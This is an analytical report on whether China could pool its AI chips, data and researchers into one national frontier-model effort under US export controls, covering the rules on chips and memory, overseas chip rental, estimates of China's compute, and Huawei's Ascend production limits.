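# Could China pool its computing power, data and researchers into one national AI effort under US export controls?

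## What a national AI effort would be, and what the export controls restrict

The chips, data and researchers that China could use to build advanced AI are spread across rival companies, state telecom operators, local governments and public laboratories. A national AI effort would put some or all of them under common direction to build a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. A pooled effort would therefore have to run on chips that Chinese organisations already hold, chips that Chinese factories can make, and chips that the United States still allows to be sold to China.

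Pooling could help China compete with the leading American AI companies, even though its total computing capacity is far smaller than America's. The research firm Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), expects the United States in 2027 to have at least six times the computing capacity available to Chinese firms. But American capacity is also divided, among OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and others, and a single Chinese project would only have to keep up with the best equipped of them. Barath Harithas made this argument in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington: "National compute totals are not what matter; concentrated capabilities are."

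Harithas projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million. The largest American training runs at the time used about 100,000 chips, so matching one would take about 2 per cent of China's total. The real share would be higher, because many of China's chips are much weaker than those in the American installations, which have also grown since. Harithas also expected China's mix of older imports, smuggled chips and domestic ones to become insufficient, since a single frontier model could need millions of chips by 2030.

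Six companies build most of the Chinese models that come near the frontier. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are specialised AI developers, while Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are internet groups that also run much larger businesses in shopping, video, games and cloud computing. Many of the country's chips are held by other organisations, including the state telecom operators (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom), city and provincial governments that have paid for their own data centres, and public laboratories such as Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) counted more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024, in every region of the country, and 856 organisations with a stake in them.

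### Chips, and the machines that make them

"Compute" means computing capacity. Analysts measure it by the number and speed of chips or by the total number of operations the chips perform. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models; Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend series are examples. Training creates a model from data, and inference runs the finished model for users. Training a large model takes weeks or months on a cluster, which is many AI chips connected by a fast network and working on one job.

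Most leading AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it running. HBM is hard to make, and a country that can produce processors but not HBM cannot produce many competitive AI chips.

Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count misleads, so totals are usually given in H100-equivalents, or H100e. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, a chip's H100e is its peak number of operations per second at 8-bit precision divided by the H100's. By that measure, Huawei's Ascend 910C is worth roughly 0.77 and Nvidia's newer B200 about 2.5. The unit leaves out memory and software, which can matter a great deal. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, scores only 0.15, yet ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than the H100 at inference because Nvidia gave it unusually fast memory. An H100e total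 is therefore a better guide to training capacity than to how many users a country's chips can serve.

Export controls also restrict the machines that make chips. Chip factories print circuits by lithography, which projects light through a patterned mask onto a coated silicon wafer. Light of a shorter wavelength can draw finer features, which allow more transistors on each chip for the same power. The most advanced factories use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China.

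Chinese factories instead use the previous generation of machines, which work with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, and print finer patterns with them through multi-patterning. This method splits one dense pattern into several coarser ones and exposes the wafer to each in turn. According to CSIS, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used it in 2022 to reach the generation that the industry calls 7 nanometres, further than many experts had thought possible. But every extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the factory tends to get fewer good chips from its machines. The lack of EUV machines thus limits both how fast a Chinese chip can be and how many China can make.

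### Four degrees of pooling

"Pooling" China's AI resources could mean any of four arrangements, and whether China could do it depends on the arrangement.

The shallowest form of pooling is a shared network that rents out capacity. If a hospital group in Wuhan needs 500 chips for a week, a national platform finds idle ones in Guizhou, sends the job there and bills the hospital. Every owner keeps its chips. China already has such a programme, the National Unified Computing Power Network, launched in 2022 and modelled on an electricity grid. Its target for 2025 was more than 300 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second), with 60 per cent of that in designated hub regions. The network matches many small jobs to idle machines, whereas training a frontier model requires holding tens of thousands of chips together for one job lasting months. CSIS calls the network China's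 most ambitious effort to centralise compute, which is too generous where frontier models are concerned.

The state could go further and decide which companies get chips, without merging their laboratories. For example, officials might give the next 100,000 Ascend chips to DeepSeek and make Alibaba and Tencent wait a year. DeepSeek would grow by using chips the other two might have had, but each company would keep its own staff, code and secrets.

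In a consortium, separate firms work on one model. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot, for example, would each contribute chips and engineers to a joint training run, keep a copy of the model, and go back to competing on the products they build with it. Before they could start, they would have to agree on whose data and methods to use and who would own the model.

The most complete form of pooling would be a single merged laboratory. Several hundred of the country's best researchers would leave their employers to work on one campus under one director, with a shared codebase and one very large computing cluster. The companies' own frontier work would stop or shrink. People usually compare this to the Manhattan Project.

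These arrangements have very different requirements. A rental network needs money and software. Directing chips requires control of the supply and a willingness to disappoint most of the AI industry. A consortium or a merged laboratory also needs people to cooperate, and people are harder to reassign than hardware. The argument in *Securing the AGI Laurel* requires only state direction of chips, because Harithas asks whether at least one Chinese laboratory could get enough of them. In principle, that could happen while the rest of the industry carries on as it is.

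### How the controls developed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the export controls. It restricts exports mainly by requiring licences. BIS reviews licence applications for some goods case by case and applies a "presumption of denial" to others, which in practice is close to a ban.

The current export controls date from October 2022. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the original rules in *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. They covered advanced chips, sales for use in supercomputers, and equipment for making semiconductors. The restricted chips were those that combined high arithmetic speed with a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia's A100 was among them, so Nvidia made two versions for China, the A800 and H800, with slower connections and nearly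 the same arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought roughly 240,000 of these two chips in about a year.

BIS closed that loophole in October 2023. Its revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), aimed at "further restricting China's ability to obtain critical technologies to modernize its military capabilities". The new rules limited arithmetic speed itself, so slowing a chip's connections was no longer enough to comply. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of the H200, an H100 successor with more memory.

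In December 2024, the US placed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) under export control through a pair of rules that included BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs summarised both in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The rules also extended US jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology, which matters because South Korean firms make most of the world's HBM. Their stated aims were to delay China's development of advanced AI and to impair its efforts to build its own chip industry. The second aim may be more important for a pooled project, because controls on finished chips do not stop Huawei from designing its own, while a shortage of memory limits how many it can complete.

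Policy then became less consistent. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, and about three months later it told Nvidia that it could resume them (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200, equivalent chips and anything less advanced from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. This was a much larger concession than the one in 2025, because the H200 has about six times the arithmetic speed of the H20.

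The speeds below are ChinaTalk's H100e totals divided by its unit counts, except those for the H200 and B200, which follow from its comparisons between chips.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate speed (H100e) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | Open until October 2022 |
| A800 | 0.32 | Open until October 2023 |
| H800 | 1.0 | Open until October 2023 |
| H20 | 0.15 | Halted April 2025, permitted again from July 2025; now case by case |
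| H200 | 1.0 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 | 2.5 | Presumption of denial |

### What American firms may sell in December 2026

As of 6 December 2026, an American company with a licence may sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X. Licence applications for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B200, still face a presumption of denial, and export controls still cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced chipmaking tools.

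Under the licence conditions published in the Federal Register, a seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half the volume of a product that it ships to customers in the United States. The seller must not divert foundry capacity from chips for American users, and the buyer must screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely. BIS also requires independent testing in the United States before export.

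The US has approved far more AI chips for sale to China than companies have delivered. BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell, according to records a House committee released in November. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and 43,000 for Baidu. All entries in the tables, which date from 11 May, are marked "Approved, not shipped".

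Little had changed two months later, on 14 July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, still had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips explain part of the shortfall. By 20 November, Nvidia had reportedly stopped shipping H200s to China, according to EconoTimes.

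The United States could also withdraw the H200 licences, so a Chinese planner could not safely build a multi-year project around the chip. Rhodium Group describes withdrawal as a possible next step in its note of 2 December. Combined with firm action against smuggling and overseas renting, withdrawal would double the projected American lead in 2027, from six times China's compute to twelve.

### Renting chips outside China

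For most of this period the controls had a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could rent time on one in another country. This was legal because BIS had held in a January 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. Since the chip stayed in a country such as Malaysia or Japan, the law did not treat renting it as an export to China.

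Chinese firms used the gap heavily. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described Alibaba and ByteDance training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. Before the law changed, ChinaTalk estimated that remote access gave China about a million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The central estimate was more than a third of all the compute available to China, and more than any other single source provided.

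ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese firms could use this capacity for large training runs, because signals take time to travel long distances. The cases Carnegie describes are evidence against this, and the technical reasoning also looks weak. Training is slowed by delays between chips working on the same job, and these chips sit together in one building. It matters little if the engineers who start the job are a thousand kilometres away.

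The gap became much narrower on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into an overseas data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a BIS measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Tencent's Japanese contract would be more than forty times the limit.

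Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting an order between sites that work as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites on a common network that share resources and balance work between them. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to an operator that needs to keep buying Nvidia chips, but less so to one that has all it wants.

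The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. BIS sees a high risk of chips being smuggled onward from these countries. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced processors made at foreign factories. This matters to a national effort because designers shut out of those factories have to compete for capacity at China's own.

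The rule leaves part of the loophole open because BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product for a user. The same chips can run a recommender or train a language model, so the exemption depends on data centres knowing what their customers do. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), though that title overstates what the rule does.

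The controls more plainly omit data centres inside the United States, because a chip that never leaves the country is never exported. These sites supply about 13 per cent of China's remote access, according to a Center for Technology and Statecraft study that Rogelberg (2026) describes in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*. ByteDance probably accounts for most of that share, renting the equivalent of about 60,000 Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, though the study's estimates range from 10,000 to 200,000. It may use some of this capacity for its other businesses rather than its AI research.

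Rented chips suit a company better than a state project, because another government can inspect the hardware and, as the November rule has just shown, cut off access at short notice. Carnegie thinks Chinese firms have probably preferred third countries to the United States because they fear American intelligence collection. A secretive national laboratory would have more reason for that fear than ByteDance does.

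Bills before Congress bear on what remains of the gap. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote use to the export control statute, so the controls could cover renting a chip as well as shipping it. The Cloud Security Act, which Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer introduced in June, is milder and would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A Senate package from August includes a yearly official assessment of China's chips, data centres and computing capacity, as Prokerala's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) reports. The assessment would restrict nothing, but public estimates of China's compute now come largely from private researchers, and ChinaTalk puts the total at between 1.8 million and 4.8 million H100e.

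## How many AI chips China has and how many it can add

ChinaTalk's central estimate within that range is 2.8 million H100e. Aqib Zakaria, who made the count for ChinaTalk in early 2026, sorted the chips by how Chinese users got access to them: legal purchase, smuggling, domestic manufacture or rental abroad. A national project could not draw on all four sources equally, so the table includes a judgement on whether Beijing could commandeer each.

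| Source of the compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Could Beijing commandeer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Yes: the chips are on Chinese soil and the large buyers are known |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | In part: many small owners and few records |
| Chips from Chinese makers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Yes |
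| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | No |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | About 1.8 million |

Beijing has little control over the roughly one million H100e rented abroad, because foreign operators and governments can cut off access. Analysts also know less about this part of the count than any other. ChinaTalk estimated it from ranges for known sites, chiefly a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and then scaled the figure up to account for unreported sites. Another analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, probably near the low end. The uncertainty hardly matters for a national project, since none of this capacity would be available to it. That leaves about 1.8 million H100e inside China.

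### The chips inside China

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD report their sales to investors. Chinese buyers bought nearly 2 million chips, but 1.5 million were H20s, which are poor for training. The chips better suited to training were about 116,000 H800s and 320,000 older A100s and A800s. The A100s and A800s add only 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Some of the A100s are now six years old, and ChinaTalk did not subtract chips that have burned out.

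The smuggling figure combines separate estimates for 2024 and 2025. For 2024, ChinaTalk adopted a median of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, whose estimates ranged from about 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many thousands of times, drawing each uncertain input at random from a plausible range. It raised its median for that year by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, after news broke of a court case over an alleged scheme by Supermicro executives to divert about $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

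*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing capacity, gives a higher median of 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the flow in two ways. On the export side, it added up indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100e went missing or were diverted, nearly nine-tenths of them in two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed. It then adjusted the total down for false allegations and up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each might handle, which gave a median of 700,000.

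Much of the gap between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates comes from Epoch AI's assumption that more of the 2025 shipments were Blackwells. Trade statistics also suggest large flows. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips, so their owners have little reason to hide them from Chinese officials. Collecting them would still be slow. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another broker arranged a $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances. Hundreds of small lots in different buildings would be hard to combine into one big cluster, and Nvidia would not service any chips that broke down.

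Domestic chips make up the largest share of the computing power China could pool, and most of them are Huawei's. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the faster 910Cs, which together provide 700,000 H100e. Alibaba's chip arm, T-Head, ranks second among domestic makers in units sold, with about 470,000, but these provide only 70,500 H100e. Baidu's Kunlunxin, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller firms supply the rest. Epoch AI reported that by April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed.

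Rated speed probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100, whereas its specifications imply 77 per cent. At 60 per cent, the 910Cs equal about 390,000 H100 equivalents instead of 500,000.

Many of these "domestic" chips also contain foreign parts. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, produced nearly three million Ascend dies (the pieces of patterned silicon inside the chips) in 2023 and 2024, in breach of American controls. A 910B contains one main arithmetic die and a 910C contains two, so all the 910Bs and 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count would need about 1.9 million. TSMC could have made every one of those dies, and McGuire thinks it may have. The existing stock is therefore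 weak evidence of what Chinese factories can make without foreign help.

### How far to trust the total

In a companion ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino started instead from how many chips China's AI services need, and he also arrived at 2.8 million H100e. He estimated that serving users takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle part of the time, so he divided by 55 per cent and got 431,000. Adding 128,000 for training brought the total to roughly 558,000. He then divided by 20 per cent, assuming that only a fifth of all the chips China has acquired are working at any moment.

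The match between the two totals is weaker support than it looks, because Corvino's total depends on his assumption that 20 per cent of chips are at work. He chose that figure from conversations and the range that others had proposed. Assuming 30 per cent lowers the total to 1.9 million, and assuming 10 per cent raises it to 5.6 million. His method also seems to count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes idle chips. Applying the 20 per cent only to chips at work gives roughly 1.4 million.

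The assumption about idle chips affects how much China could gain from pooling, as well as the count. If four-fifths of China's chips are idle, then for a year or two a government could gain more computing power by using them than by making new ones. But Corvino's idle share includes chips in transit, new clusters still starting up and reserves for future demand, and a planner could not use all of those.

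China's National Data Administration put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025, according to a government speech cited in a reader comment on ChinaTalk's count. (A petaflop is a million billion operations per second.) The figure is quoted without a number format, which is needed to convert it to H100s. An H100 performs about 1 petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and 2 petaflops in 8-bit, so the official total equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations and 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit ones. The 16-bit result is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million inside China, but that doesn't prove officials counted 16-bit operations.

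Using customs data, Epoch AI finds that about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e is similar, at about 9 per cent of its world total of 20 million. The two estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took much of its sales and production data from Epoch AI.

### Who holds the chips

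No public register lists the owners of China's AI chips. The Chinese magazine Caijing, as summarised by ChinaTalk, compared the 2024 spending of three groups that build AI computing centres. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were on course for more than 130 billion yuan of capital expenditure between them. China Mobile and China Telecom planned 84.5 billion. Local governments and state-owned firms invested at least 27.5 billion between January and October, though the records for this group are very incomplete.

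On these figures, organisations that the state owns or runs accounted for nearly half the spending, and Beijing could direct their chips without involving private companies. The true share is probably lower, because Caijing's first group does not include ByteDance, and capital spending also pays for buildings, power supply and ordinary servers. The figures also don't show which chips each group bought. For a training project, 10,000 H800s in one Alibaba building could be more useful than a larger number of weak chips spread across ten provinces.

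Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in a podcast interview that China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them: "AI is a parallel computing problem, isn't it?" ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* disputes this, arguing that a single total for computing power hides large differences in quality. Even if Huang is right, China would need to make a very large number of weaker chips.

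### How an Ascend chip is made

Three kinds of company make an Ascend chip. SMIC makes the logic dies, which do the arithmetic. Memory makers, mainly China's CXMT, produce memory dies, thin them and stack them into HBM. A packaging plant then mounts the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring that carries data between them.

Huawei cannot sell a chip with a part missing, so the scarcest part sets the output:

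finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Packaging yield is the share of assembled chips that work. Suppose Huawei has 7 million memory stacks, each chip needs eight, and the packaging yield is 70 per cent. Huawei could assemble 875,000 chips, of which about 600,000 would work. Even if SMIC delivered logic dies for 3 million chips, Huawei would still end up with about 600,000 working chips and would have to store the remaining dies.

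A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) appears to have limited China's output of AI chips more than SMIC's manufacturing capacity has. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month for chips of the 7-nanometre generation and better at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Its baseline forecast for Huawei's Ascend AI chips requires at most 20,000 of those wafers a month. If SMIC used all its advanced capacity for Ascend, it would produce tens of millions of dies a year. McGuire reports that, for 2025, SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies but complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked HBM.

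That forecast was too low if Epoch AI's later estimate of 800,000 chips for 2025 is correct. Huawei had more foreign memory than many analysts expected. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that four-fifths went to Huawei. A teardown of the 910C found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix alongside logic dies from TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026.

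### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected the same number. The chips come in several versions because Huawei designed them around the memory it could get. The table's last column is each count multiplied by the chip's rated speed relative to an H100, which is about 0.5 for either version of the Ascend 950 and a little under 0.8 for the 910C.

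| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Chinese HBM thus supports about one chip in six. Half the chips use no HBM. Huawei built the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic per byte of data, so slow memory hinders it less than most other work. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes a second to and from its memory, compared with 4 for the 950DT.

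Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, but Epoch AI expects them to supply enough memory for just 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026. CXMT started about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and should reach 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. A full year at the later rate would supply nearly a million Ascends. Epoch AI's estimate is a quarter of that because CXMT reaches 30,000 only in December, so its average for the year is much lower, and because a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Most of the memory that CXMT starts in the autumn therefore reaches Huawei's customers in 2027.

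Other chip designers also want the memory. Epoch AI's estimate allocates Huawei 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and all the output of a smaller maker, XMC. Each 950DT made with this memory needs four stacks, so 240,000 finished chips contain just under a million stacks. The example above assumed 7 million stacks, which is closer to the size of the foreign stockpile than to what Chinese factories could supply this year.

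### Why Huawei stays far behind Nvidia

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 23 million H100s. Huawei's 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) are less than 4 per cent of that. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is on average nearly seven times as fast.

The absolute number is more encouraging for a Chinese planner, because it means adding in one year almost half as much compute as ChinaTalk found in all of China. But the rest of the world is growing faster. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Huawei would need to match that pace just to keep its share.

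Huawei will struggle to increase its output of AI chips once the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is gone. Epoch AI expects that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei will produce chips with the computing power of roughly 1 million Nvidia H100s a year by 2028, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. That would be little more than Huawei's output in 2026, and production would probably dip in between. The estimate excludes smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR that need no HBM, so actual output could be much higher. Huawei's published roadmap includes no more such chips up to 2029, though a severe HBM shortage could change its plans.

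Smuggled memory would help Huawei make more AI chips, but its output would remain far below Nvidia's. Epoch AI modelled a case in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese makers supplied to it. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100 equivalents, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The smuggling would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI calls a flow of that size implausible.

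By 2028, memory is no longer the only major constraint. Epoch AI splits the computing gap between Nvidia and Huawei into how much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) each company has and how much compute its chips provide per gigabyte of it. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which makes the total gap nearly 200 times. In 2028, the memory advantage shrinks to 11 times but the advantage per gigabyte grows to 9 times, which leaves a gap of about 100 times. China could therefore make far more memory and still be far behind, because Huawei's Ascend chips provide too little compute per gigabyte.

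China's AI chips are weak largely because of the factories that make them. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. SMIC's next process, which also does not use EUV light, should increase density by only about 20 per cent.

Huawei can also make its dies larger or put more of them in a package, but larger dies are more likely to be defective. If defects are spread evenly, yield falls exponentially with area. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a 70 per cent yield. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. By the same formula, dies the size of the 910C's (665 square millimetres) would yield about 18 per cent, and dies the size of the 950's (400 square millimetres) about 35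 per cent.

Epoch AI's account of the smaller dies would explain why Huawei's 2026 chip is slower than its 2025 one. It supports McGuire's view that the decline was a sign of Chinese factories having trouble making powerful chips in quantity. It also shows that Huawei had a sensible reason for the change, since a slower chip that SMIC can make in volume adds more compute than a fast one that mostly comes out defective.

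McGuire forecast that Huawei would produce under 3 per cent of Nvidia's computing power, falling to 1 per cent by 2027. He also ran an "aggressive" case that doubled Huawei's output to 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which put Huawei at 5, 4 and 2 per cent of Nvidia's computing power. McGuire was arguing for keeping the export controls, but doubling the numbers was a fair test of his case.

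McGuire treated 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as an extreme case, but that is now Epoch AI's central estimate. Analysts may have undercounted Huawei's chips by half, and they could do so again. An error of that size would hardly change the comparison with Nvidia, but it would matter much more to a project inside China, where the equivalent of 800,000 more H100s could allow two large clusters instead of one.

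The gap narrows only towards the end of the decade, and only on generous assumptions. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100 chips in 2030 if, by the end of that year, China were starting 2 million memory wafers a month and using 30 per cent of them for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). That would be at least thirteen times Huawei's 2026 output, but no more than 18 per cent of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028.

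### The H200s that stopped in Hong Kong

Imports could have added substantially to China's computing power in 2026. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300s that year, with a 90 per cent range of 150,000 to 600,000. At about 2.5 H100s to a B300, his central estimate equals about 800,000 H100e. He expected legally imported H200s to supply about 60 per cent of that, or roughly 480,000 chips, and Huawei's domestically made Ascends about 25 per cent. Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad through proxies would make up the rest. McGuire considered a much larger volume of imports, calculating that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than its own factories could make in a year until 2028 or 2029.

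Few of the H200s have reached users on the mainland. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 each, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, so the total would be around 100,000 if each received that many. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. That is consistent with 100,000 chips at a plausible price of $24,000 each.

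AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that a much larger number of H200s, about 600,000, were in storage in Hong Kong and had not entered mainland China, citing two people familiar with the matter. At the same price they would be worth more than $14 billion, six times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either Nvidia has not yet booked most of them as sales, or the sources overstated the number.

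If the number is roughly right, the chips that Grunewald expected were built and shipped, but Beijing kept them out because it did not want to depend more on American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that American export law already treats Hong Kong as part of China, so moving the chips from Hong Kong to the mainland mainly requires Beijing's approval. The move would add a third to the 1.8 million H100e inside China. Giving the chips to a merged national laboratory would be harder, because the American licences cover particular customers and Washington could respond by stopping all further sales.

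Grunewald's total may still prove about right, but for reasons he did not foresee. He expected Huawei's domestic production to add the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s. Epoch AI now estimates 880,000 from all of Huawei's Ascend chips, many of which have foreign parts or use memory other than HBM. Adding that output and the 100,000 H200s to ChinaTalk's count suggests that China will end 2026 with roughly 2.7 million H100 equivalents on its own soil. This figure allows for a small overlap between the counts and excludes any chips smuggled this year.

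### What money could speed up

To add AI chips quickly, Beijing would spend first on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT plans to use less than 9 per cent of its memory wafers for HBM in 2026, rising to 20 per cent in 2028. Beijing could order a faster shift, compensate the company for lost sales of ordinary memory, and pay for new factories. But some of the equipment is hard to get. Stacking memory requires etching tiny holes through each die and filling them with metal to form vertical wires. The tools that fill the holes are under export control, as are American etching tools, though Tokyo Electron's etching tools are not. CXMT would also need practice to make good stacks consistently.

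The state could also direct existing HBM supplies to Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that by 2028 other Chinese designers, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, will take 35 per cent of CXMT's HBM. If Huawei got that share too, its output would rise by nearly half, to about 1.5 million H100e. But the other designers would then have none, and China's total would rise only if Huawei's Ascend chips deliver more computing power per stack of HBM than theirs do. Such an order would do much more to concentrate compute in one project than to increase it.

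China could increase its supply of logic dies faster than its supply of memory, because SMIC could give Huawei's Ascend chips a larger share of its advanced wafers. This would help little while memory is short. It would become worthwhile if Huawei designed chips with more computing power per gigabyte of memory, but SMIC's capacity could then become the limit.

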